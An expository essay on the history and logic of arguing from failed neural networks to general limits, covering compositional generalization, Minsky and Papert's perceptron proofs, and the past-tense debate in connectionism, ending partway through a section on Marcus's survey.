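# Whether early failures of neural networks show what current networks cannot do

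## From one failed network to a claim about all networks

Artificial neural networks are computer programs, loosely modelled on the brain, that learn a skill from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Since the 1960s, critics have argued from the failures of particular networks to limits on neural networks in general. Their examples range from simple pattern detectors of the 1960s to the large language models of the 2020s, and the ability most often in dispute is combining familiar parts in new ways. The dispute matters to connectionism, a research programme, prominent from the 1980s, that models the mind with neural networks. People recombine words and ideas all the time, so a network that cannot do so is a poor model of human thought. The dispute also matters to engineers, because a limit on all networks would limit every product that relies on them.

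### Units, weights and training

A network consists of connected units. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a strength called its weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the plan that nearly all networks follow. A unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that sets the sum to zero if it falls below a threshold. For example, two inputs with activations of 1 and weights of 0.7 and −0.4 give a sum of 0.3. The units are arranged in layers. Input units receive the data, output units give the answer, and hidden units lie between them. Since all the units do much the same calculation, a network's abilities depend mainly on its weights.

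Those weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The most common method, backpropagation, needs a set of inputs paired with the desired outputs. After each example, the training program compares the network's output with the desired one, works backwards from the output layer to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure, a form of gradient descent, is repeated many thousands of times. A conventional network is one that gets its abilities this way, with no hand-built operations on symbols or variables.

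Words must be coded as numbers before a network can process them, and the choice of code affects what the network can learn. In a one-hot representation, each item has its own input unit. With four verbs, "walk" might be 1000 and "jump" 0001, and nothing in the code makes "jump" more like "run" than like any other word. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units that other items share, so training on "run" can also change how the network treats "jump". Hidden layers tend to develop distributed representations on their own. NETtalk, a 1987 network that converted English text into speech sounds, learned to represent consonants and vowels as two different patterns across all its hidden units.

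In a feedforward network, activation flows one way, from input to output. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, and its hidden layer receives both the current item and its own activation from the previous step, which gives it a rudimentary memory (see the textbook chapter *RNNs and LSTMs*). The transformer replaces that loop with attention, a learned calculation of how much information to move from one position in the sequence to another. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls it the standard architecture for large language models. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compares attention to the way an ordinary computer looks up an address in its memory, and argues that attention lets transformers recombine what they have learned.

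### New combinations of familiar parts

Combinatorial generalization means handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Many papers call it compositional generalization, although, as *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) points out, that name can also cover the chaining of functions or whole tasks. A small grid makes the idea concrete. A network has to turn commands into actions, and the experimenter trains it on ten of these twelve cells:

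| Verb | alone | twice | three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | WALK WALK | WALK WALK WALK |
| run | RUN | RUN RUN | *held out* |
| look | LOOK | LOOK LOOK | LOOK LOOK LOOK |
| jump | JUMP | *held out* | JUMP JUMP JUMP |

The test consists of "jump twice" and "run three times". A program that only stored the ten training commands could answer neither. A network that had learned what "twice" does to any verb would answer "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) states the general condition that the parts and the rules for combining them all occur in training, but none of the test combinations do. "Jump four times" would be a different kind of test, because "four times" appears nowhere in the grid. The held-out cells, by contrast, lie inside what the psychologist Gary Marcus called the training space,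 the set of all inputs made up only of feature values that occurred in training.

The ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts is useful because combinations multiply much faster than parts. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) uses the simplest case, with two factors that are each present or absent. The model trains on examples with neither factor, only the first, or only the second, and is then tested on the two together. With ten such factors, the same scheme would train on 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) note that anyone who knows the words "purple" and "walrus" can understand "purple walrus" without having heard the phrase before. A related property, systematicity, links abilities so that a mind that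 can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".

The share of possible combinations included in training also affects how well a network handles the missing ones. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on simple shapes, varying both the share of combinations in the training data and the number of pictures of each. Models that saw many combinations a few times each did better on the missing ones than models that saw few combinations many times. The same network design can therefore fail when trained on few combinations and succeed when trained on more.

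### Four claims

Suppose a network fails on "jump twice". An argument from that failure to the limits of current AI passes through four claims:

1. This trained network failed this test.
2. This architecture fails however anyone trains it.
3. Every conventional network fails.
4. Today's larger systems fail too.

Only the claim about the trained network is an observation. That network came from one architecture, one set of data, one training schedule and one random set of starting weights, and changing any of them can alter the result. Sethi and colleagues tested the effect of the random seed on how networks handle values outside the training range, rather than new combinations. They trained the same architecture ten times on the same pictures of arrows, at every angle from 45° to 315°, changing only the seed, and then had the networks draw arrows at the missing angles. Four of the ten networks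 drew all of them accurately, with average errors below 2°. Three were off by 8° to 15° on average, and three had average errors above 30° near 0°. A researcher who had trained only one network could have reported either that the architecture extrapolates or that it does not. Such variation is a reason to generalize cautiously. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), which studied recurrent networks with about 40,000 parameters and three runs per condition, explicitly does not extend its findings to other tasks, other architectures or longer training.

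Even if one architecture failed under every kind of training, others might still succeed. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, reports that recurrent networks got 12.5% of commands right when "jump" had appeared only on its own in training, while a convolutional network, which has no recurrent loop, got 69.2% right on the same test. The convolutional network had not fully learned the rule, but nobody could have predicted its score from that of the recurrent networks.

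The claim about every network must also be limited to "conventional" networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is easy to prove networks can do whatever symbol-processing machines can do, because one can build a network that mimics a computer's circuits. The serious dispute is therefore about what networks learn to do through training, without anyone building in the answer.

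If every conventional network failed, large language models would fail too, since they are conventional networks. But writers often skip the general claim and cite an old result as if it applied to current systems. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes one such case. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that small, automatically generated additions to a reading-comprehension test fooled many of the best systems of the time but not people. The strongest system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one version of the altered test; by 2019 a newer model scored 69. Papers from 2020 nonetheless cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman asked anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it.

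Researchers still make such broad claims. McCoy and colleagues write that neural networks generalize poorly to new combinations, and cite six works published between 1998 and 2025. Those works cover systems ranging from small 1990s networks to large language models, so a reader cannot tell from the citations how well any particular current system generalizes. In a 2025 review of the field, Griffiths and colleagues distinguished between networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data and large language models. They reported that the former, including newer architectures, had often failed to generalize systematically. The evidence for large language models was more positive, though a gap remained between them and people.

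### What can support a step

A mathematical proof can extend a claim from one network to all networks of a kind without further experiments, but only if its premises hold, which needs checking for each new system. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that a transformer that has to answer at once cannot solve many problems that require a sequence of steps. The proof remains correct, but it does not apply to a model that writes out its intermediate steps before answering, because each step adds to what the model can compute.

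Without a proof, a representative sample of networks can give some support to a claim about all networks, as a poll does for a claim about an electorate. The sample has to vary in the respects that might matter, such as architecture, size, training data and random seed. McCoy and colleagues partly achieved this when they studied a different question, whether networks contain symbol-like structure. They looked inside networks of three architectures trained on small tasks and inside seven large language models, and found it in all of them. Published failures rarely form such a sample. Bowman drew ten papers at random from those at a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained language models. Five studied only BERT, a model from 2018, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. The choice of model made a large difference on one test of commonsense reasoning, where BERT did slightly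 worse than chance and DeBERTa, a later model with a nearly identical architecture, reached 96%.

A failure seen in only a few networks can support a claim about later ones if an explanation traces it to a property that the later ones share. In a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. To explain such failures, McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop well-structured representations only for combinations that occur in their training data. Their example is word2vec, a 2013 program that stores a separate list of numbers for each word. If "queen" never occurred in its training data, training would not have brought the numbers for "queen" into the right relation to those for "king". That would explain a failure in any system that works as a lookup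 table, but McCoy and colleagues leave to future work whether more complex networks share the weakness. Until someone answers that question, the explanation can't be applied to today's models.

### How much one failure shows

The claim that every conventional network fails a task is false if a single one passes, however many failed before it. Griffiths and colleagues use the term "existence proof" in this sense, for networks that handled sequences longer than those in their training. No single failure refutes the opposite claim, that some conventional network can do the task after suitable training, because the next network may pass. A success counts as a counterexample only if the held-out combinations were absent from the training data and the network had no hand-built machinery for the task. Even then, it does not show that most networks have the ability, or that the successful one would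 pass a harder test.

A failed test may not even show that the network tested lacks the ability. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does under the conditions of a given test. Millière and Rathkopf collect cases in which language models had a competence that their performance did not show. In one study, people outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. In another case, a small transformer had already formed a general method for a kind of addition, but memorized answers kept interfering with it until later in training. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure supports the absence of a capacity only if no equally good explanation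 of the failure is compatible with the capacity's presence.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into numbers. Take two hypotheses about a class of networks. Either the class is incapable, and every member fails the test, or it is capable, and at least some members pass after suitable training. Give each hypothesis a probability of one half. Let *q* be the chance that a network from a capable class fails anyway, because it was too small, had too little data, started from unlucky weights or faced an unfair test. After one failure,

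P(incapable | failure) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1 / (1 + *q*).

If *q* is 90% and we test one network from each of 100 incapable classes and 100 capable ones, all 100 networks from the incapable classes fail, and so do 90 of the others. Of the 190 failures, 100 come from incapable classes, or about 53%, so a single failure barely raises the probability of incapacity from the initial 50%. If *q* is only 20%, there are 120 failures, and the probability rises to about 83%. In the rotation experiment, six of ten networks fell short of full success although the architecture was capable of it. With a *q* of 60%, a single failure would put the probability of incapacity at about 63%.

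A critic and a defender can therefore agree on every detail of an experiment and still draw different conclusions from it, because they disagree about *q*. To settle that, they need to find out how often networks known to have the ability fail the same test.

The same calculation shows why one success may not prove that a class of networks is capable. Suppose that 10% of networks from capable classes pass, and that 5% of those from incapable classes also pass because test items leaked into the training data. One pass then lowers the probability of incapacity from 50% to 33%. It would lower it to zero only if the test had no such leaks.

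Further failures strengthen the case for incapacity to the extent that they are independent. With a *q* of 90%, ten independent failures would raise the probability of incapacity to about 74%. Ten networks with the same architecture, similar size and the same training data are not independent, since whatever made one fail probably affected the rest. If a single shared cause decides all ten results, they count as one failure and the probability stays at 53%.

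## Minsky and Papert's 1969 proof about perceptrons

The best-known early argument against neural networks rests on a proof rather than on failed experiments. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proved that a class of networks called perceptrons cannot do certain simple tasks, whatever their weights. Many people then thought the result applied to all neural networks.

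### The machines the proof covers

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958. According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 input units arranged as a 20 × 20 "retina", 512 association units and 8 output units. Each association unit received fixed connections from at most 40 of the inputs, and training changed only the weights between the association units and the output units. Rosenblatt's group had a mathematical guarantee, the perceptron convergence theorem, that if some setting of these weights classifies all the training examples correctly, training will find one in a finite number of steps. The theorem does not establish which tasks have such a setting.

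Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, took up that question for an abstract version of the machine. Their perceptron has a fixed set of yes-or-no tests, φ₁ to φₙ, which play the part of the association units. Each test gives 1 or 0 for a picture *X*. With a weight α for each test, the perceptron answers "yes" if the weighted sum of the results exceeds a threshold θ:

α₁φ₁(*X*) + α₂φ₂(*X*) + … + αₙφₙ(*X*) > θ.

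A perceptron's weights and threshold can take any values, but its tests need some restriction. Otherwise one test could compute the answer to the whole task, and a perceptron could do any task. Minsky and Papert therefore studied perceptrons with restricted tests. In a perceptron of order *k*, each test depends on at most *k* points of the picture. In a diameter-limited perceptron, each test depends only on points within a small circle.

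### Exclusive-or

The most famous example concerns a single threshold unit connected directly to two inputs. Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of the two inputs is on. Let the unit have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a constant *b* (the threshold with its sign reversed), so that it answers "yes" when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is positive. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) sets out the four conditions that the unit would have to meet:

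1. Neither input on, answer "no": *b* < 0
2. Only the first on, answer "yes": *w*₁ + *b* > 0
3. Only the second on, answer "yes": *w*₂ + *b* > 0
4. Both on, answer "no": *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, and therefore *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > −*b*. Since *b* is negative, −*b* is positive, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must be positive too. But the fourth condition requires it to be negative. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find a solution.

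Adding one hidden unit removes the problem. In a network that Olazaran describes, the hidden unit has a weight of 1 on each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input directly with a weight of 1 and the hidden unit with a weight of −2.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Sum at the output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
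| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | no |

Researchers knew this years before 1969. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022) cites a theorem in Rosenblatt's 1962 book and adds a general argument. A threshold unit can act as a NAND gate, a circuit element that is off only when both its inputs are on, and engineers can build any logical function out of NAND gates. A large enough network of threshold units can therefore compute any such function, though the field had no way to train one at the time.

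By the book's definition, a perceptron can compute exclusive-or. The hidden unit in the table is a test that depends on two points, so the whole network is a perceptron of order 2. The four inequalities rule out only perceptrons of order 1. Minsky and Papert's main results concern how the order that a task requires grows with the size of the picture.

### Parity and connectedness

For some tasks, the order does not grow at all. A figure is convex unless there is a gap on the straight line between two of its points. A perceptron can check for such gaps with tests on three points at a time, however large the picture, so convexity has order 3.

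Parity is the opposite extreme. The task is to say whether the number of black points is odd, and exclusive-or is the version with two points. Minsky and Papert proved that at least one test must depend on every point in the picture. Their proof supposes that a perceptron of order *k* computes parity on *n* points, and runs as follows:

1. Rewrite each test as a weighted sum of simpler ones, each of which comes on only when every point in some group is black. No group has more than *k* points.
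2. Parity depends only on *m*, the number of black points, and not on where they are. One can therefore average the weights over all rearrangements of the points, and the averaged perceptron still answers correctly.
3. The averaged sum depends only on how many groups of each size are entirely black. For pairs that number is *m*(*m* − 1)/2, and for groups of *j* points it is a polynomial in *m* of degree *j*. The whole sum is thus a polynomial of degree *k* at most.
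4. This polynomial must lie below the threshold at *m* = 0, above it at *m* = 1, below it at *m* = 2, and so on up to *n*. That takes *n* crossings, and a polynomial of degree *k* can cross a given level at most *k* times. So *k* is at least *n*.

Even where suitable weights exist, they may be useless in practice. The exclusive-or network extends to *n* points if every group of points gets its own test, with a weight of (−2)^(*j*−1) for a group of *j* points. For 20 points this takes more than a million tests, and the largest weight is 524,288 times the smallest in magnitude. Minsky and Papert complained that earlier perceptron researchers had given little attention to the size of the weights or how long they take to learn.

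A picture is connected if all its black parts are joined. An example with three long parallel bars illustrates why a diameter-limited perceptron cannot detect connectedness. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If the two links go to different bars, the figure is connected. If both go to the same bar, the third bar is disconnected. The bars are so long that no test covers both ends.

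When both links are at the top, the figure is disconnected, so the weighted sum *s* must not exceed θ. Moving only the left link to the bottom connects the figure, so this must add some positive amount *a* to the sum, lifting it above θ. Moving only the right link must do the same by some positive amount *b*. Moving both links adds *a* + *b*, because the tests at each end give the same results as when only that end's link moved, so the sum again exceeds θ. The perceptron therefore classifies the figure as connected, even though the top bar is now loose. This is the same argument as the exclusive-or proof, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

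Limiting how many points each test can depend on, instead of its diameter, does not help. Minsky and Papert found that, for a picture of 100 × 100 points, a perceptron for connectedness needs tests that each depend on many hundreds of points.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that people cannot do these tasks at a glance either. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the book's cover showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. This reply helps defend the perceptron as a model of human perception, which is how Rosenblatt intended it, but it is a weaker defense of the perceptron as a general-purpose learning machine, because an ordinary computer program solves both tasks easily, one step at a time.

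### From one layer to many

The theorems establish that an architecture fails however anyone trains it, which is the second of the four claims that lead from one failed network to the limits of current AI. They establish this more firmly than any experiment could, because they rule out every setting of the weights.

The theorems even cover some networks that learn in two layers. If each hidden unit connects to only a few points of the picture, and a single threshold unit adds up the results, the network is still a low-order perceptron, whether or not its hidden units are trained. But the proofs do not apply once hidden units may connect to the whole picture, or once there are more layers between input and output. They therefore cannot support the third claim, that every conventional network fails. Block made this objection in his review, writing that the simple perceptron was a first step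 for Rosenblatt's group and that Minsky and Papert had treated it as the final design.

In their last chapter, Minsky and Papert offered an opinion about machines with many layers. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's attractive features, such as its learning theorem, would carry over, and they reported "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called it "an important research problem" to confirm or reject this judgement, and allowed that somebody might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem. Their doubt was about training; nobody disputed that many-layered networks could represent exclusive-or. Gary Marcus later made a similar contrast, between what a network can represent and what it can learn, central to one of his arguments.

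Minsky and Papert had some evidence for their pessimism. They wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, generally with disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the problems became harder, and making them bigger seldom helped much. But nearly all these projects lacked a good method for training hidden layers. Because the failures shared this cause, a hundred of them were little better as evidence about all networks than a few would have been.

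### Backpropagation and the 1988 reply

The missing method, backpropagation, became widely known in 1986. Early researchers had used units that jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold. A small change in a weight usually has no effect on such a unit, so the error can't be used to tell which way to adjust the weight. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) used units with a smooth S-shaped response, which let them apply backpropagation to hidden layers. They observed that networks without hidden units tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Exclusive-or requires the same output for "both on" and "neither on", even though these inputs are opposites, and a different output for the two cases in between. Hidden units can solve this problem by learning new features that regroup the inputs.

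Rumelhart and colleagues' network learned exclusive-or, and Olazaran reports that they concluded Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer machines had been "misplaced". They conceded that backpropagation, unlike the perceptron procedure, can fail to find a solution even when one exists, because it can get stuck at weights that no small change improves. This had rarely mattered in the tasks they tried.

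A single multilayer network that learns exclusive-or refutes the claim that none can. Minsky and Papert did not contest this in the chapter they added to their book in 1988, but they objected that backpropagation was "merely a particular way to compute a gradient", and so a form of hill-climbing, the old technique of improving a solution by small steps. They wrote that everyone in the early years of the field had known that hill-climbing solves easy problems and usually becomes impractical for large ones. Nobody had proved much about which problems backpropagation would solve reliably.

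Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, gave the exclusive-or network as an example. It needed 2,232 training steps, each presenting one of only four possible inputs. Learning to output "yes" for one of the two correct cases is much easier than learning both together, and *Perceptrons* had shown that in some situations the added difficulty of combining tasks in one network can grow without limit. Papert suggested that the new theories might rest on "quicksand", since all the demonstrations used toy problems and no analysis showed that the networks would perform as well on problems of realistic size.

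This was a fair criticism of the evidence available in 1988, because success on a problem with four inputs is little evidence about a problem with millions. It was a poor prediction, though, because gradient descent now trains language models with billions of weights. It also did not follow from the theorems about perceptrons. Those theorems assume a limit on how many points, or how wide an area, each test may depend on, and networks trained by backpropagation need not obey that limit. Cheaper computing was part of what changed. Minsky told Olazaran in an interview that "efficient" learning had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, and that a million was now "not so bad". But Papert noted that the small networks of the 1980s could easily have run on the machines of 1970, so cheaper computing does not explain why the first demonstrations came so late.

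### Whether the book caused the decline

Research on neural networks shrank in the late 1960s and stayed small through the 1970s, especially in the United States. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a 2021 textbook, calls it the "dominant narrative" that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* caused this decline. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) still repeats this view, saying that the book "abruptly curtailed" the optimism of the time. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the proofs alone did not settle the matter, and that people came to read them as the end of neural networks because a rival approach was establishing itself. That approach was symbolic AI, which builds intelligent programs out of explicit rules and symbols.

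The dates in Olazaran's earlier thesis support him. Two of the three main American groups had left the field before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group had moved to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems, and the group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to robotics after its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt continued with little money. His main backer, the Office of Naval Research, made grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Marvin Denicoff, who helped fund such research at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

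Minsky and Papert could have contributed to the decline in neural network research before their book appeared, because their arguments were already circulating. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) contained some of the work, and Olazaran notes that many of the arguments were well known by the mid-1960s. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". The 1988 edition, published after interest in networks had revived, argued instead that progress had already slowed for lack of new results. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT at the time, remembered Minsky and Papert's hostility as a real obstacle. The book probably did little to start the decline, but it made recovery harder.

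It could do so because few people remained to point out the difference between the theorems and the opinion. Block's review was the main reply from Rosenblatt's side. Supporters of symbolic AI had little reason to press the point, and in 1976 two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. Olazaran starts from the premise that evidence alone never ends a scientific controversy, so he was always likely to find a social explanation. But the mathematics independently supports him here, since the theorems don't rule out trained networks with many layers. Papert wrote in 1988 that the book had demonstrated "something much less" than the death of neural networks. He blamed the misreading on a habit in AI of asking whether a kind of machine is good or bad in general, when he and Minsky had asked which tasks it is good for.

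## Networks that learned the English past tense

The revival of neural networks in 1986 brought the argument about their limits into psychology. That year, Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* described a network that turned the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. One set of weights handled both regular verbs, such as "walk", and irregular ones, such as "go". No part of the network corresponded to the rule "add -ed", and Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that children need not learn such a rule either. They compared language to a honeycomb, whose hexagonal pattern can be described by a rule but comes from balls of wax pressing against one another.

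Rumelhart and McClelland chose the past tense because children's mistakes with it were standard evidence that the mind uses rules. Many children first say "came", then say "comed" for a while, and later return to "came". They are unlikely to have copied "comed" from adults. Children can also form the past tense of verbs that are new to them. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko taught invented verbs such as "rick" to children, who often produced "ricked".

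### How the 1986 model worked

The network had a fixed number of input units, but verbs vary in length, so Rumelhart and McClelland coded each verb as an unordered set of sound triples, each containing a sound and its two neighbours. "Came" has three: start–*k*–*ay*, *k*–*ay*–*m* and *ay*–*m*–end. With 35 speech sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, even without counting word boundaries, and linking every input triple to every output triple would have taken about two billion connections. They therefore replaced the sounds with broader features, such as "vowel" or "voiced", which reduced the network to 460 input units and 460 output units. Each triple switched on 16 units, plus many units for similar triples, so that what the network learned about one verb would spread to verbs that sounded like it.

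Training changed only the weights of the 211,600 connections between input and output units and the thresholds of the output units. The network had no hidden units, and the training method was Rosenblatt's perceptron procedure from the 1960s. If an output unit stayed off when it should have come on, the program raised the weights from all the active inputs by 1 and lowered the unit's threshold by 1. If the unit came on wrongly, the program did the reverse. The model was in effect 460 perceptrons, each learning to predict one feature of the past-tense form.

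The 506 verbs fell into three groups by frequency:

| Verbs | Regular | Irregular | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most frequent | 2 | 8 | trained alone for 10 rounds |
| 410 of medium frequency | 334 | 76 | added for the next 190 rounds |
| 86 of low frequency | 72 | 14 | held out for testing |

After the first ten rounds the network did well on its ten verbs. When the 410 new verbs were added, most of them regular, its performance on the irregular verbs dropped, and for about 20 rounds it favoured forms like "gived" over "gave". It then slowly recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 training verbs. Children go through a similar sequence. Like preschool children, the network also tended to leave verbs ending in *t* or *d* unchanged, as adults do with "hit".

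Most of these results came from a kind of multiple-choice test. The researchers supplied a few candidate forms, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", and measured how well each fitted the active output units. Testing all possible strings of sounds throughout training would have taken more than three years of computer time, so they did this only for the 86 held-out verbs. In that test, they counted every form whose strength exceeded 0.2 as a response.

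Some of the free responses were impressive. The network gave "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", although it had not been trained on either verb, and it never used the wrong variant of the regular ending, which sounds different in "walked", "jogged" and "patted". Other responses were bizarre, such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". For six regular verbs, including "jump" and "soak", no form reached the threshold.

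The network's score on the 72 new regular verbs depends on how it is counted. Rumelhart and McClelland left out the six verbs that got no response and reported that the correct form passed the threshold for 60 of the other 66, or 91%. With the six included, the figure is 83%. For 12 of the 60, a wrong form also passed the threshold, so the network gave only the correct form for 48 of the 72, or 67%. Pinker and Prince used this strictest count in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) and reported a failure rate of 33%.

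Rumelhart and McClelland had anticipated this criticism, noting that people are imperfect too, since Berko's young subjects produced the regular form for only 51% of her invented verbs. Pinker and Prince answered that such experiments are known to underestimate what children can do, and that children outgrow these errors. Adults can produce the past tense of "soak" and do not say "membled". The distinction between competence and performance therefore excused the children's errors more easily than the network's, because the network faced no time pressure or unfamiliar instructions.

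### Three kinds of fault

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince wrote the most detailed critique of the model. Their objections fall into three groups, depending on whether fixing the fault would require changing the coding of words, the training schedule, or the kind of network.

The coding lost information about order. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which contain exactly the same triples, so the model could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have the same sounds but no triples in common. The coding also made it as easy for the network to learn to reverse a word, turning "pit" into "tip", as to copy it, although no known language forms words by reversal. It complicated even the regular ending. To get from "kill" to "killed", the network had to replace the triple *i*–*l*–end with two others, although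 in speech a *d* is simply added after the *l*.

The training schedule produced the childlike dip in performance. When the 410 verbs were added, the share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to about 80%, and the errors began at that point. Pinker and Prince checked records of four children's speech and found that regular verbs made up about half of each child's verb vocabulary throughout, with no jump before the errors began. Plurals provided further evidence that children make such errors without a jump. Very few English nouns have irregular plurals, so these never dominate a child's vocabulary. Yet Adam, one of the four children, said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

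Both of these faults are specific to one model, and a better code or schedule might remove them. Other objections apply to networks in general. In a symbolic theory, the regular rule contains a variable that stands for any verb stem, whatever its sounds, and adds the ending to it. The 1986 network had no such variable, only connections between particular sound features, so a new verb would get its ending only if it shared enough features with verbs from training. Pinker and Prince thought this was why the network produced no past tense for "jump" or "pump".

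They also objected that the network didn't represent individual words. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so the network had to treat them alike, although their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". When two patterns became active together, the network had no way to keep them apart and produced mixtures such as "slept" for "slip". Finally, the three sounds of "-ed" follow the same pattern in adjectives made from nouns, such as "hooked" and "horned", and the plural ending varies in a parallel way in "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses". Linguists explain all of these with a few general rules of pronunciation, but a network that handles only the past tense has to learn the pattern separately, and networks for the other endings would each have to learn it again.

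### Invented verbs

In 1993 Sandeep Prasada and Pinker tested the objection about variables by asking people to put invented verbs into the past tense. Some of the verbs sounded like ordinary English and some did not. Similarity to real verbs mattered for irregular patterns. People readily accepted "splung" as the past tense of "spling", which resembles "cling" and "fling", but not "nust" as the past tense of "nist". It seemed not to matter for the regular ending, since people were as willing to add "-ed" to the odd "ploamph" as to the familiar-sounding "plip".

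The 1986 model depended on similarity in both cases. It often failed to add the ending to strange-sounding verbs, and produced forms such as "freezled" for "frilg" and "sprurice" for "smairf". These verbs were better evidence than the original 72 because the experimenters chose them to separate the two accounts. Unfamiliar sounds should make a large difference if knowledge of "-ed" is a set of associations between sounds, and no difference if it is a rule about any stem.

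James McClelland did not accept that people are this uniform. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, he and Patterson set out each side's predictions. The account of Pinker and his colleagues predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that people apply it whatever a word's sound or meaning, and that brain damage can impair it while leaving irregular verbs intact. The connectionist account predicts the opposite on all three points. So even perfect uniformity in a network would not settle whether the network resembles people, because the two sides disagree about how people behave.

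### How far the 1988 critique reached

Pinker and Prince left open the possibility that a network could produce past tenses. They distinguished three ways to understand a network model. On the first view, which they called implementational connectionism, the model shows how brain-like hardware carries out the rules of a symbolic theory. On the second, eliminative connectionism, it makes those rules unnecessary. The third view falls in between, keeping symbols and rules but leading theorists to very different ones. Pinker and Prince mainly criticized the eliminative view. They argued that many of the model's defects were either impossible to repair or repairable only "by copying tenets of the maligned symbolic theory".

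The weakness of this argument is that it seems to cover every outcome. If improved networks fail, the critics are right, and if one succeeds, it must have copied the rules. But Pinker and Prince offered a way to tell whether a successful network had copied the rules, by asking why it has the structure it does. If its designers took the structure from the theory of rules, the network implements that theory. If they had an independent reason for the structure, and the regular behaviour follows from that structure, the rules are dispensable.

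Pinker and Prince also questioned the model's successes. They sketched a simple program that stores candidate rules, strengthens each one whenever a verb fits it, and lets the candidates compete. Such a program would also alternate between "spoke" and "speaked", so the same behavior in the network was no evidence against rules. In another case, the network seemed to make the same error as children for a different reason. It produced forms like "ated" by blending "ate" with "eated". Children also say "wenting", which suggests that they have mistaken "went" for the basic form of the verb. In an experiment by the psychologist Stan Kuczaj, errors like "ated" almost vanished when children heard the correct basic form first.

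### Marcus's survey of 21 models

Dozens of models followed, and comparisons between them were easy to get wrong. One symbolic learning program beat the available networks by a wide margin on unseen verbs. But the network in that comparison was unusually poor, and a different network then did better than the symbolic program.

Gary Marcus, a former student of Pinker's, surveyed 21 network models of the past tense in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) and concluded that those closest to a rule combined with a memory for exceptions did best. The successful models had some means of copying any stem and attaching an ending.

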